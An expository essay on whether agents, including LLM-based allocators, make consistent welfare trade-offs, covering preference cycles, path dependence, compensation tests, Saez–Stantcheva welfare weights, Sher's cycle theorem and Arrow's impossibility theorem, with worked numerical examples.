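# Consistency of welfare trade-offs that autonomous agents make across many separate decisions

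## What it means for separate decisions to add up

An agent that distributes care, money or work usually decides one case at a time, and nearly every decision helps some people and leaves others worse off. Economists, moral philosophers and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers have asked whether such decisions are consistent, meaning that a single ranking of outcomes could explain them all. The agent may be a person, a committee or software. In current research, the software is most often a large language model (LLM), a program that learns from text to answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary language.

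Suppose a software agent spends a health charity's money. On Monday it can fund either programme A, home nursing for people with a severe illness, which would yield 100 years of good health in total, or programme B, physiotherapy for people with a moderate disability, which would yield 150. It funds A because A's patients are much worse off, and it judges that 50 extra years do not make up for that. On Tuesday new money comes in, and the agent chooses between B and programme C, check-ups for people in fairly good health, which would yield 225. It funds B for the same reason. On Wednesday it chooses between A and C, and funds C because it judges the difference of 125 healthy years, more than A's entire yield, too much to give up.

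Each choice is easy to defend, yet no ranking of the three programmes is consistent with all of the choices. Any ranking must put one programme at the top, and one of the choices will contradict it: Wednesday's if A is at the top, Monday's if B is, and Tuesday's if C is.

Sensible reasons lead to such loops quite easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007) describes Jay, who has three job offers, ranging from stimulating but badly paid to dull but very well paid. He prefers the more stimulating of two jobs when the difference in pay is small, but he prefers the dullest job to the most stimulating one because the difference in pay is large, so his preferences form a loop. A loop can also arise without such a threshold. In an example by George Schumm, retold in the encyclopedia's *Preferences* (2006), someone compares three boxes of Christmas ornaments, each with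 a red, a green and a blue ball. They prefer box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball, and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball. In each comparison, they find the balls of the other two colours equally attractive.

### The basic terms

Welfare is how well people's lives go. The charity measures it in years of good health; other agents use income or hours of work. A welfare weight is how much one unit of benefit to a group counts in a decision, relative to one unit for another group. If the agent compares programmes by weighted benefit, Monday's choice of 100 healthy years for A's patients over 150 for B's implies that a year for A's patients counts more than 1.5 times as much as one for B's. Tuesday's choice implies that a year for B's patients counts more than 1.5 times as much as one for C's. Together, these choices imply that a year for A's patients counts more than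 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5) as much as one for C's. But on Wednesday the agent chose 225 years for C's patients over 100 for A's, which implies that a year for A's patients counts less than 2.25 times as much, so no fixed set of weights fits all three choices.

A social ordering is a ranking of outcomes for everyone affected that is complete (any two can be compared) and transitive (if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C). The agent's three choices in the charity example cover every pair, but they violate transitivity. A social welfare function is a formula that turns everyone's welfare levels into one number, and so ranks outcomes. The simplest version adds the levels up. A ranking by number is always transitive, so an agent that followed such a formula would never make all three of those choices. *Sources of transitivity* gives a small example in which three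 people disagree about which fruit is best and the figures represent the strength of their desires.

| | Apples | Bananas | Cherries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alan | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Betty | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Chico | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Sum | 11 | 7 | 3 |

Addition puts apples first and cherries last. If Alan, Betty and Chico vote on each pair instead, the results don't form a ranking, because Alan and Chico prefer apples to bananas, Alan and Betty prefer bananas to cherries, and Betty and Chico prefer cherries to apples. The same can happen to one agent that compares options on several criteria, such as severity, numbers and cost, and chooses from each pair the option that most criteria favor.

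A chain of preferences that returns to its start, as these do, is a cycle. Path dependence means that the final result depends on the order in which the decisions came, with the options and information otherwise the same. Suppose the charity can fund only one programme in the end, and the agent compares two of them and then sets the winner against the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, B wins and then loses to A. If it starts with A and C, C wins and then loses to B. The programme that enters last gets the money every time, so whoever draws up the agenda decides who receives care. (Social choice theory has a formal condition against this, Charles Plott's path independence.)

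### Three faults

The clearest fault is a cycle among outcomes, where an agent prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A cycle leaves the agent without a best option, and it may expose the agent to a money pump, a series of trades that the agent accepts one by one and that is certain to leave it worse off. Having a good reason for each judgment doesn't prevent a cycle. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) imagine an LLM choosing among three equally useful military targets. Attacking the first would make civilians watch soldiers die, attacking the second would damage allied tanks, and attacking the third would destroy a religious site. The model could judge the first worse than the second, the second worse than the third, and the third worse than the first, and give a morally respectable reason each time.

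An agent may give one ranking without cycles, then a different one when the order of the questions, or of the options within a question, changes. Wasson and colleagues gave five LLMs (GPT-5.2 and versions of Llama, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok) pairs of short stories about moral violations and asked which was worse, then repeated every pair with the stories swapped. The swap changed the ranking or the pattern of violations in 26 of 30 comparisons, but it changed whether the choices passed the most lenient test for having a ranking in only 8. A check for cycles would therefore have missed most of these changes. The models answered without a reasoning step, and models that deliberate first may do better.

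An exchange rate is the number of units of benefit to one group that an agent treats as equal to one unit for another. Exchange rates that do not multiply out are harder to see. In *Lack of multiplicative transitivity in person trade-off responses*, Schwarzinger, Lanoë and colleagues (2004) explain that someone who equates treating 1 patient in state A with treating 10 in state B, and 1 in B with 10 in C, should equate 1 in A with 100 in C. None of the 39 students whose answers they analysed met even a minimum version of this requirement.

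People can rank groups consistently and still trade them off at inconsistent rates. *The person trade-off method and the transitivity principle* (Dolan and Tsuchiya, 2003) reports interviews with 130 residents of York, who first ranked five ages by who should get five more years of life and then said how many people of one age would balance a fixed number of another. In one group of 29, the average answers made 100 people of the lowest-ranked age equal to 59 of the middle one, and 100 of the middle one equal to 52 of the highest. Together these rates imply that 100 people of the lowest-ranked age equal 31 of the highest (0.59 × 0.52 ≈ 0.31), but the direct comparison gave 43. A choice between 35 people of the highest-ranked age and 100 of the lowest would therefore go to the 35 under the implied rate but to the 100 under the direct one.

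It is less clear how much of this is a real fault. The multiplication test assumes that a rate holds at every scale, but Dolan and Tsuchiya suspected that respondents also cared about the absolute difference in numbers. The mismatch grew when they raised the fixed number from 100 to 1,000, as that explanation predicts. A person with such a concern could still have a sound ranking of programmes that no fixed rate can express. The order of the questions also mattered when the fixed number was 100. Respondents who were asked the direct question second instead of first answered 31 on average, close to what their other answers implied. When the fixed number was 1,000, the order made almost no difference to the direct answer.

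### Four things that look like faults

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as objectives, values or norms. The charity's week shows why, because the same three choices could come from an agent with nothing wrong with it.

Circumstances may have changed between decisions. If an outbreak on Tuesday night made the check-ups far more valuable, programme C on Wednesday is a different option from programme C on Tuesday, and the choices no longer contradict one another. The agent may also have changed its mind. Dolan and Tsuchiya note that their own respondents may have revised their ranking of ages during the interview, which would be instability rather than intransitivity. They admit that it would be hard to tell when the revision took place.

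Choices that look inconsistent may instead reflect a justified concern for past allocations. If A received money on Monday, the agent may decide that on Wednesday it is someone else's turn. It is then following a history-dependent rule, which takes past allocations into account, and it is comparing "A for a second time" with "C for the first time". *A confusion about preference orderings*, an online discussion of money pumps, makes the general point that an agent content to go round from A to B to C forever may have an acyclic ranking of whole histories. This is correct but dangerously permissive, because any record of choices becomes consistent if the description of every option includes its date. The defence works only if there is a reason, independent of the choices, why the history should matter.

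Ties and gaps in the ranking can also make an agent's choices loop without the agent being inconsistent. If the agent regards all three programmes as equally good and tosses a coin, its choices can form a loop. Where there is a gap, neither option is better and they are not equal. The usual way to tell a gap from a tie is to improve one option slightly, for example by supposing that B would yield 151 healthy years instead of 150. This makes B better than A if the two were tied, but not if there is a gap between them. Gaps are not cycles in the agent's preferences, but they can still leave it worse off over a series of decisions. In John Broome's example, which *Dynamic Choice* discusses, Abraham cannot rank obeying God against saving his son. He may reasonably set out for the mountain, and he may reasonably turn back at its foot, but if he does both he ends up worse off than if he had stayed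 at home, because his son no longer trusts him.

Random variation can also produce cycles. An agent with one firm ranking may occasionally slip, and an agent that decided each of the three pairs by a fair coin would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are cycles. One week with a cycle therefore proves very little. Repeating the choices helps, because slips around one ranking average out. But such slips may not fully explain the cycles in LLMs' choices. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, put repeated comparisons to seven open-weight LLMs (models whose internal parameters anyone can download) and found that noise around a single ranking could not account for the cycles. A mixture of several rankings, each free of cycles, often predicted the answers better. Wasson and colleagues,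 using other models and a stricter test, found that a mixture of rankings could account for only 13 of their 60 sets of choices. Whether mixtures explain the cycles is unresolved, and the question matters in practice because, under a mixture, two patients in the same position can get different answers if the model happens to draw on different rankings.

### Why the question is sharper for artificial agents

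Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues argued in *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (2001) that people who make moral and legal judgments in isolation also produce a pattern they would reject if they could see it whole. Their test is to put judgments that each seemed sensible side by side and see whether anyone wants to change one. Hsee, Blount and Loewenstein reviewed many studies in which preferences between two options shifted systematically depending on whether people saw them together or one at a time. Institutions often keep cases apart. American lawyers may not tell a jury about awards in other cases, and each regulator sets penalties for its own field. Sunstein and colleagues wrote that even scandalous inconsistencies can last indefinitely because hardly anyone looks at the overall pattern, and they proposed "coherence commissions" to look for them.

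Decisions are more completely separated when software makes them than when people do. In the simulation behind *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (2025), an LLM hands out jobs one after another to a community of recipients, and each recipient's welfare is their running total of jobs. An allocator like this can take past decisions into account only if somebody supplies the totals. In the experiment in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), two agents take turns buying supplies. Every step is a separate call to a model, and the agent's whole history goes in as one message. If a designer left Monday's history out of that message to save space, then on Wednesday the agent would have no record of Monday's decisions to stay consistent with.

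Many copies of one model may also work at the same time, each on its own case and without seeing the others' decisions. Chawla and colleagues point out that a user receives a single sampled answer, so a model's preferences can look stable in aggregate while individual users get quite different ones. The charity's three choices could come from three copies on the same morning, in which case no copy would have contradicted itself and someone would have to check the charity's accounts to find the contradiction. Software is much easier to examine than a jury, though, because a researcher can put the same question to it a thousand times.

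*Is Incoherence Outrageous?*, a reply by Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues to their critics, reports that Mark Kelman questioned the importance of coherence. He has a point, because an agent can be consistent and still make bad trade-offs. An agent that gave the severely ill no weight in any decision would never produce a cycle. But inconsistency can also harm people. In the charity's case, the severely ill get their nurses if the rival programme is physiotherapy and lose them if it is check-ups, even though their need is the same either way.

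### What each kind of evidence can show

Formal results in welfare economics and social choice establish what follows from stated conditions, such as which rules can never produce a cycle, but not whether any real agent meets those conditions. Whether a given dependence on order or history is a fault is a question for moral philosophy that data cannot answer. Formal models of artificial agents show which designs could keep a consistent ranking if built as described.

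Statistical tests check whether one ranking could have produced a record of choices, and how often chance alone would produce a record at least as inconsistent. The result depends heavily on which data are tested. When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all conditions, four of the five models' averages each formed a consistent ranking that matched none of the individual sets of choices. Experiments hold the options and the information fixed, which rules out changed circumstances, but the stakes are mostly hypothetical, and a result about an LLM applies only to the version tested. In simulated allocation, researchers can follow thousands of linked decisions and know every recipient's welfare because they set the numbers themselves. Public records cover decisions about real money and real patients, but other explanations for apparent inconsistency are hardest to rule out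 there because budgets, knowledge and governments all change between decisions.

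## Local welfare weights and the global ranking they imply

Fixed welfare weights rule out cycles, but most people would give a group more weight when it falls behind and less when it catches up. Each decision then changes the weights for the next one. Since the 1930s, economists have tried to work out when judgments about one change at a time combine into a ranking of outcomes.

### Compensation tests

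In 1939, Nicholas Kaldor and John Hicks each proposed a way to judge policies without weighing one person's welfare against another's. Under Kaldor's test, a change is an improvement if those who gain could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not they actually do so. Hicks counted a change as an improvement if the losers could not afford to pay the gainers to give it up.

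Tibor Scitovsky, in *A Note on Welfare Propositions in Economics* (1941), pointed out that a change and its reversal can both pass Kaldor's test. Suppose policies A and B each leave Ana with one item and Ben with another. The items are indivisible, so the only useful compensation is a swap. The figures show how well off Ana and Ben are, each on their own scale.

| Policy | As delivered (Ana, Ben) | After a swap (Ana, Ben) |
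|---|---|---|
| A | 2, 6 | 7, 3 |
| B | 6, 2 | 3, 7 |

A move from A to B helps Ana and hurts Ben. If they swapped items under B, they would have 3 and 7, which is better for both than the 2 and 6 they have under A, so the move passes. A move from B back to A helps Ben and hurts Ana. A swap under A would give them 7 and 3, which is better for both than 6 and 2, so this move passes as well. The contradiction arises because the test never compares the two policies as they stand. It compares A as delivered with B after a swap, and then B as delivered with A after a swap. (Hicks's test has a matching weakness, since a change and its reversal both pass it when no compensation is feasible in either direction.)

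Scitovsky's remedy was a double test, in which a change must pass Kaldor's test and its reversal must fail it. Two policies can then never beat each other. W. M. Gorman (1955) found that three or more policies can still form a cycle, in which each beats the next and the last beats the first.

| Policy | As delivered (Ana, Ben) | After a swap (Ana, Ben) |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1, 9 | 8, 2 |
| Y | 5, 5 | 2, 10 |
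| Z | 7, 1 | 6, 6 |

X gives the two people 1 and 9, Y gives them 5 and 5, and Z gives them 7 and 1. Y beats X because a swap under Y can give 2 and 10, which is better for both than 1 and 9, while no swap under X is better for both than 5 and 5. Z beats Y because a swap under Z can give 6 and 6, while no swap under Y is better for both than 7 and 1. X beats Z because a swap under X can give 8 and 2, while no swap under Z is better for both than 1 and 9. A government that followed the double test could therefore go from X to Y to Z and back to X, and count every move as an improvement. This could not happen if the winners actually compensated the losers, because each move would then leave both people better off than before.

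### Weights in place of compensation

Welfare weights compare gains and losses directly, so hypothetical payments are unnecessary. Economists who study taxation have usually derived the weights from a social welfare function. If the function adds up everyone's utility, a person's weight is the amount by which an extra dollar would raise their utility, so poorer people normally get larger weights. Other economists infer weights from existing policies. Saez and Stantcheva (2016), in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*, proposed choosing the weights directly. In their approach, a tax system is optimal if no small budget-neutral reform could increase the weighted sum of gains and losses.

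Person i has a positive weight gᵢ(T) under the current tax policy T, and a reform changes that person's tax bill by ΔTᵢ. A small reform that leaves revenue unchanged is desirable if the weighted sum of these changes, Σ gᵢ(T) × ΔTᵢ, is negative. If one person has a weight of 2 and another a weight of 1, shifting a dollar of tax from the first to the second gives −2 + 1 = −1, so it is desirable. The reform changes T, so it may also change the weights.

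These weights are attractive because they can express ideas of fairness that a sum of utilities leaves out, while the usual formulas for optimal taxes keep their form. In *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights Imply Inconsistent Comparisons of Tax Policies*, Sher (2024) examines several of Saez and Stantcheva's examples. Libertarian weights rise with the tax a person already pays. Poverty-relief weights are 1 for everyone below the poverty line and 0 for everyone above it. Equality-of-opportunity weights depend on a person's rank among people from a similar background. None of these rules comes with a ranking of whole tax systems, and Sher asks whether any ranking could agree with them.

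### Four approved decisions that leave one group worse off

An example with three groups shows what can go wrong. Groups 2 and 3 always have a weight of 1. Group 1's weight is 1 plus group 2's total gain since the start, perhaps because the agent thinks a group needs more protection when another gets ahead of it. The agent accepts any change for which the weighted sum of the groups' gains and losses is positive.

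| Step | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Group 1's weight before the step | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | +1 | −0.9 | 1 | 1 − 0.9 = +0.1 |
| 2 | +1 | 0 | −1.9 | 2 | 2 − 1.9 = +0.1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | +1.1 | 2 | −1 + 1.1 = +0.1 |
| 4 | −1 | 0 | +1.1 | 1 | −1 + 1.1 = +0.1 |
| Total | 0 | 0 | −0.6 | | +0.4 |

The agent accepts all four steps. At the end, groups 1 and 2 are back where they began and group 3 is 0.6 worse off. The scores still add up to +0.4, because the agent counted group 1's gain in step 2 as +2 but the loss of that gain in step 4 as only −1. A fifth step that gave group 3 its 0.6 back would score +0.6 and return everyone to the start, so the weights imply that the starting point is better than itself.

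An agent that updated its weights continuously would not notice the problem either. Group 1's weight changes only during steps 1 and 3, when group 1 neither gains nor loses anything, so the scores would be the same however often the agent recalculated its weights.

An agent can also coherently care how groups stand relative to one another. The weights in this example are inconsistent because group 2's gains increase group 1's weight, but group 1's gains don't increase group 2's. If group 2's weight were also 1 plus group 1's gain, step 3 would score −2 + 1.1 = −0.9, and the agent would refuse it. The corrected weights follow from a single social welfare function, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₁x₂, where x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the three groups' gains since the start.

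### The condition for a single ranking

Mathematicians have a general test for whether a set of changing weights could come from one function. The three groups' weights, g₁, g₂ and g₃, may each depend on x₁, x₂ and x₃. Together they form a vector g, an arrow in three-dimensional space. If the weights come from a social welfare function W, this arrow points in the direction in which W rises fastest. Sher's 2021 version of the paper compares the weights to the slopes of a hillside. If you know the slope at every point, you can find the difference in height between any two places by adding up the slope along a path between them. If the weights don't come from any function, no hillside has these slopes, and different paths between the same two points can give contradictory answers.

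The test uses the curl of g, a second vector that measures how far the arrows circulate around a point. The weights can come from a social welfare function only if g is perpendicular to its own curl everywhere:

g₁(∂g₃/∂x₂ − ∂g₂/∂x₃) + g₂(∂g₁/∂x₃ − ∂g₃/∂x₁) + g₃(∂g₂/∂x₁ − ∂g₁/∂x₂) = 0

∂g₁/∂x₂ is the rate at which group 1's weight changes as group 2 gains, and so on. Each bracket is one component of the curl and compares how two groups' weights respond to each other's welfare.

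Only the ratios between weights matter for a decision, so g may be the gradient of W (the vector of its slopes) multiplied by a positive factor m that varies from place to place. The curl of this product is the cross product of the gradients of m and W, which is always perpendicular to the gradient of W and therefore to g, so the condition holds whenever W exists. Conversely, by Frobenius's theorem, if smooth weights satisfy the condition throughout a region, a suitable W exists around every point in it. Economists call such weights integrable. With more than three groups, every set of three must satisfy the condition.

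In the four-step example, only the weight g₁ changes, rising by 1 for each unit that group 2 gains. The first two brackets are therefore 0 and the third is 0 − 1 = −1. Since g₃ is 1, the expression equals −1, and no social welfare function fits these weights. In the repaired version, ∂g₂/∂x₁ is also 1, so the third bracket becomes 0 and the condition holds.

### When weights are safe

With only two groups, this kind of cycle cannot occur as long as the weights are smooth, positive and dependent only on the two groups' welfare. At any point, the ratio of the weights determines how much group 2 would have to lose to offset a small gain for group 1. Following that ratio from point to point traces an indifference curve, a line of outcomes that the agent regards as equally good. The curve slopes downwards because both weights are positive, and exactly one curve passes through each point because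 the weights are smooth. Every small change that the agent accepts moves it to a higher curve, so a series of accepted changes can never return it to its starting point. A third group makes cycles possible, and the four-step example relies on trade-offs with group 3 to complete one. The curl condition gives the same result for two groups, because the arrows lie in a plane and their curl is perpendicular to that plane, and therefore to the arrows.

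If each group's weight depends only on that group's own welfare, the weights imply a consistent global ranking for any number of groups. Every term in the curl is zero because no group's weight responds to another group's welfare. Integrating each group's weight from a fixed starting level to its present welfare, and summing the results over all groups, gives the social welfare function. An agent can still give steep priority to the badly off and use a different schedule of weights for children than for adults.

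Neither guarantee covers an agent that makes large changes and scores them with the weights it had beforehand. Suppose each of two groups has a weight of 1 divided by its welfare, and that they start at 1 and 4. Moving them to 4 and 1 gives the first group 3 units at a weight of 1 and takes 3 units from the second at a weight of ¼, so the proposal scores 3 − 0.75 = +2.25. Once the agent has accepted it, the proposal to move back also scores +2.25. The weights are consistent, since they come from the sum of the logarithms of the two groups' welfare, which is the same for both outcomes. The agent reverses itself, much as in Scitovsky's case, because it scores a large change with weights that are right only for a small one. It could avoid this by updating the weights along the way or by comparing the sums of logarithms directly.

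### Sher's theorem

Saez and Stantcheva's weights depend on quantities such as tax paid and consumption, which are related to people's welfare but differ from it. Sher worked out exactly when this matters. In his model, a person who earns income z pays tax on it, consumes the remainder c, and bears a cost of effort v(z). The person's welfare depends on c − v(z).

Sher calls a system of weights structurally utilitarian if, for every person i and any two combinations of consumption and income, c − v(z) = c′ − v(z′) implies gᵢ(c, z) = gᵢ(c′, z′). This means a person's weight can change only if their welfare does. Two people with the same welfare may still have different weights, for instance because one is disabled. The condition therefore applies the rule about a group's own welfare to taxation. The proof in Sher's online appendix uses the same construction, integrating each person's weight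 up to their present welfare and summing over people. Weights are structurally utilitarian if and only if they come from an additive social welfare function of this kind.

Sher uses two principles to turn judgments about small reforms into a ranking of tax policies. If every small move along a smooth path of policies is desirable by the weights that apply at that point, the policy at the end is better than the one at the start. If the weighted gains and losses cancel at every point along the path, the two policies are equally good. Both principles follow from calculus for a utilitarian, but Sher adopts them as axioms for other weights, by the same analogy with utilitarianism that supports Saez and Stantcheva's rule for small reforms.

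His main theorem is that weights which are not structurally utilitarian always produce a cycle. There are four tax policies, all raising the same revenue, such that

T₀ ≺ T₁ ∼ T₂ ≺ T₃ ∼ T₀

where ≺ means "is worse than" and ∼ means "is equally good as".

If the weights are not structurally utilitarian, there must be people whose weight can change while their welfare stays the same. Sher's proof raises the tax rate on these people's earnings and cuts their lump-sum tax (a fixed amount that does not depend on income) by just enough to leave them as well off as before. Nobody gains or loses, so the old and new policies are equally good, but these people now have a different weight. The proof then adds a small transfer of money between them and some other people. Since the relative weights have changed, the terms of the transfer can be set so that it makes things better before the change in tax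 rates and worse after it, or the reverse. The two tax policies, each with and without the transfer, form the cycle. To hold revenue constant, Sher adjusts the taxes of a third set of people, again without changing their welfare.

This simple version requires a separate tax schedule for each person. When everyone faces the same schedule, no substantial change in taxes leaves everyone indifferent, so Sher uses changes in which some people gain and others lose, but the weighted sum of gains and losses is zero. The argument is longer but still ends with a cycle of four policies.

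### Tax paid, poverty and the missing variable

Sher's libertarian example shows the cycle in numbers. Half the people live in the east and half in the west, and nobody can move. Earning an income of z takes effort that lowers a person's welfare by z²/2. Under policy P, easterners pay a lump sum of 0.5 and no tax on their earnings. They choose to earn 1, consume 0.5 and lose 0.5 to effort, so their welfare is 0. Westerners face a tax rate of 100 percent, so they earn nothing, pay nothing and also have a welfare of 0. Policy Q swaps the two treatments. Each policy also has a version that transfers 0.1 from every easterner to every westerner.

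| Policy | Tax per easterner | Tax per westerner | Welfare in the east | Welfare in the west |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P with transfer | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 |
| Q | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Q with transfer | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.1 | 0.1 |

Everyone is indifferent between P and Q. Sher connects them by a smooth series of policies that keeps everyone's welfare at 0 and revenue constant, so P and Q are equally good whatever the weights. For the same reason, P with the transfer and Q with the transfer are equally good. Libertarian weights rise with tax paid, so easterners count for more under P, and the transfer away from them is bad. They pay nothing under Q and count for less, so the same transfer is good. Q is therefore worse than Q with the transfer, which is as good as P with the transfer, which is worse than P, which is as good as Q. A utilitarian would avoid this cycle,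 because the transfer has the same effect on everyone's welfare in both cases and so must be equally good or bad in both.

The result that two groups are safe applies to weights that are functions of the two groups' welfare. This example has only two groups, but its weights also depend on tax paid. Because people can change how much they work, two policies that produce identical welfare can involve different tax payments and so have different weights. The 2021 version shows that libertarian weights do come from a social welfare function if incomes are fixed, because a person who cannot adjust their work loses exactly what they pay, so tax paid is just another measure of their welfare.

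Weights for poverty relief fail in a similar way. With the same effort cost and a poverty line at a consumption of 0.8, someone who earns 0.5 and consumes 0.625 has a welfare of 0.625 − 0.125 = 0.5. Someone who earns 1 and consumes 1 has a welfare of 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. They are equally well off, but only the first counts as poor. A reform that moved a person from the first position to the second would lower their weight without making them better off. Sher still finds a cycle when the weight falls smoothly as consumption rises towards the poverty line, instead of dropping suddenly there. He concludes that weights that depend on consumption but not on the cost of work will in general lead to cycles.

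The theorem assumes that a lump-sum tax does not affect how much people choose to work. Sher notes that the condition for consistency changes without this assumption. In 2021 he conjectured that a similar result would hold, but he had not proved it. His framework also excludes weights that depend on other people's position, such as those for equality of opportunity. The curl condition is the better guide for those weights because they have the same kind of cross-dependence as group 1's weight in the four-step example.

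### Were the weights meant only for small reforms?

One defence is that Saez and Stantcheva never claimed to rank whole tax systems. In a passage that Sher quotes, they wrote that in their approach "there is no social welfare objective primitive that the government maximizes". On this view, the weights help a government decide what to change next from its current tax system, and it is unfair to combine those separate judgements and criticise the result.

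Sher answers that in the traditional theory, an overall objective is what justifies a condition for a good small reform, so someone who drops the objective has to explain why the condition still matters. Sher also argues that any overall ranking a government formed would conflict with the weights on some small reforms. Considering only policies close to the existing one does not avoid the problem, because the cycles in the 2021 proof can lie arbitrarily close to it.

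These answers are persuasive, but the defence has some force when decisions are small and infrequent. In the four-step example, suppose that the gains and losses of groups 1 and 2 shrink from 1 to 0.1, and the score of each step from 0.1 to 0.001. The loop still works, but group 3 now loses only 0.006, a hundredth of the original loss. A finance ministry that made one such reform a year would need 400 years, and a very unlucky sequence of proposals, to cause the same loss as the original four steps. An agent that makes 400 small allocations a day could cause it in one day, especially if someone else chose which options to offer it. The defence is therefore much weaker for an automated allocator than for a legislature.

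The agent in the four-step example has made group 3 worse off and nobody better off, whatever it believes about rankings. So it also doesn't help to reject Sher's two principles, deny that a chain of improvements must add up to an improvement, and say that the weights only guide action.

As a practical compromise, an agent can freeze its weights at one reference point for a whole round of decisions. In the four-step example, an agent that kept group 1's weight at 1 would reject step 2, which would score 1 − 1.9 = −0.9. The resulting ranking is consistent but depends on when the agent froze the weights. An agent that updates them between rounds can still complete the loop, though more slowly. An agent with frozen weights also ignores real changes in need until the next update.

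Marc Fleurbaey and François Maniquet had already objected in 2018 that weights applied directly to tax changes can yield a transitive ranking that respects everyone's preferences only if the weights rely on a social welfare function. Unlike Sher, they did not prove a theorem about when weights are consistent, and they were more optimistic about social welfare functions. They thought these functions were flexible enough to include many ideas of fairness, because fairness can guide how one measures and compares people's well-being. Sher's result allows for this, since each person's welfare can enter the sum through a different function that reflects morally relevant characteristics.

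The dispute stems from a conflict that Amartya Sen, and later Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, identified. A consistent ranking cannot both reflect moral considerations beyond people's preferences and treat two outcomes as equally good whenever everyone is indifferent between them. Sen took this as a reason to question the indifference principle, while Kaplow and Shavell took it as a reason to leave out the additional moral considerations. Saez and Stantcheva's approach seemed to avoid this choice only because it gave up consistency.

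Sher thinks libertarians should not have wanted weights. People who regard taxation as something like theft believe that it is bad in itself, though other purposes may sometimes justify it. They do not believe that an extra dollar matters more when it goes to someone who has paid a lot of tax. A ranking can count the badness of taxation separately without creating a cycle, but it would then rank some outcomes above others even though everyone is indifferent between them. No choice of weights can reproduce such a ranking, because a weighted sum of gains and losses is zero whenever nobody gains or loses.

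## Choosing in stages: what social choice theory proves

An agent can also make trade-offs without welfare weights, by comparing options on several criteria and picking the one that does better on most of them. Suppose it must choose one of three plans for four groups. Its criteria are total welfare, the welfare of the worst-off group, and the number of groups whose welfare is at least 5, the level it considers a decent standard of living.

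| Plan | Welfare of the four groups | Total | Worst-off group | Groups at 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 20, 6, 1, 1 | 28 | 1 | 2 |
| Y | 10, 4, 4, 4 | 22 | 4 | 1 |
| Z | 5, 5, 5, 3 | 18 | 3 | 3 |

X beats Y on the total and on the number of groups at 5. Y beats Z on the total and on the worst-off group. Z beats X on the worst-off group and on the number of groups at 5. The agent's choices form a cycle, although each criterion alone gives a clear ranking. As with the charity's three programmes, the plan that enters the comparison last always wins.

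The three criteria rank X, Y and Z just as Alan, Betty and Chico ranked apples, bananas and cherries, so the agent behaves like a committee that votes on each pair. The Marquis de Condorcet discovered this paradox of majority voting in 1785.

### Arrow's theorem

Condorcet and his contemporaries took particular voting methods and studied their properties. Kenneth Arrow, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, worked in the other direction. In 1951 he listed properties that a method for combining rankings should have, and asked which methods have them all. In their modern form, there are five conditions:

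- Unrestricted domain: the method works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Social ordering: the result is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, the collective ranking puts it higher.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.

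Arrow proved that no method satisfies all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting on pairs satisfies every condition except social ordering. Livson and Prokopenko (2025) strengthened the result in *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox*, showing that any method that meets the other four conditions will, for some combination of individual rankings, produce a cycle through every option. Such a cycle leaves no option in first place, whereas a cycle among only three of ten options might still leave another option that beats all the rest.

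Independence is the least obvious condition. Jean-Charles de Borda's method, which gives points for rank, violates it. With 2 points for first place and 1 for second on each criterion, X, Y and Z all score 3. If we add a plan W that gives the groups 19, 4, 0 and 0, which is worse than X for every group, the four places earn 3, 2, 1 and 0 points, and tied plans share the points for their places. X then scores 6, Z 5, Y 4.5 and W 2.5. X is now ahead of Y, although every criterion ranks the two as it did before.

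Arrow was considering rankings made by people, but the mathematics is the same if the rankings come from criteria. An agent that meets new options every day needs a method that handles many combinations of rankings. With the three criteria here, any combination of strict rankings of three plans can occur. To produce a given combination, one can assign the plans one, two and three groups at 5 or more in any order, set each plan's worst-off group anywhere below 5, and then raise or lower the best-off group to get the required order of totals.

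Critics of the theorem often reject independence, but an agent that decides one case at a time can hardly avoid it. If the agent sees only X and Y on Monday, how its criteria rank Z cannot affect that decision. Dictatorship is less objectionable among criteria than among people. An agent could reasonably put the worst-off group first and use its other criteria only to break ties. It would then rank Y above Z and Z above X, but it would also give up any amount of total welfare for the smallest gain to the worst-off.

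Such an agent can also score the plans, an option Arrow ruled out for committees. He considered only methods that use the order in which each person ranks the options, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. An agent that adds up welfare across groups has already accepted that welfare can be compared between them. If it adds the total, the worst-off group's welfare and the number of groups at 5, X scores 31, Y 27 and Z 24. These scores rank the plans, so the order in which the agent compares them cannot affect the result. But the agent must choose how much weight to give each criterion, and the weights can change which plan wins. If the worst-off group's welfare counts three times and the number of groups at 5 counts twice, Y wins with 36 to X's 35 and Z's 33.

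### Path independence without a ranking

Arrow first defended the demand for a ranking on the grounds that collective choice should be rational. James Buchanan objected in 1954 that Arrow was transferring a property of individuals to groups. In the second edition of his book, in 1963, Arrow argued instead that transitivity makes the final choice independent of the path that leads to it. This argument is especially strong for an agent that decides in stages, because the order in which it receives options may be accidental or chosen by someone else.

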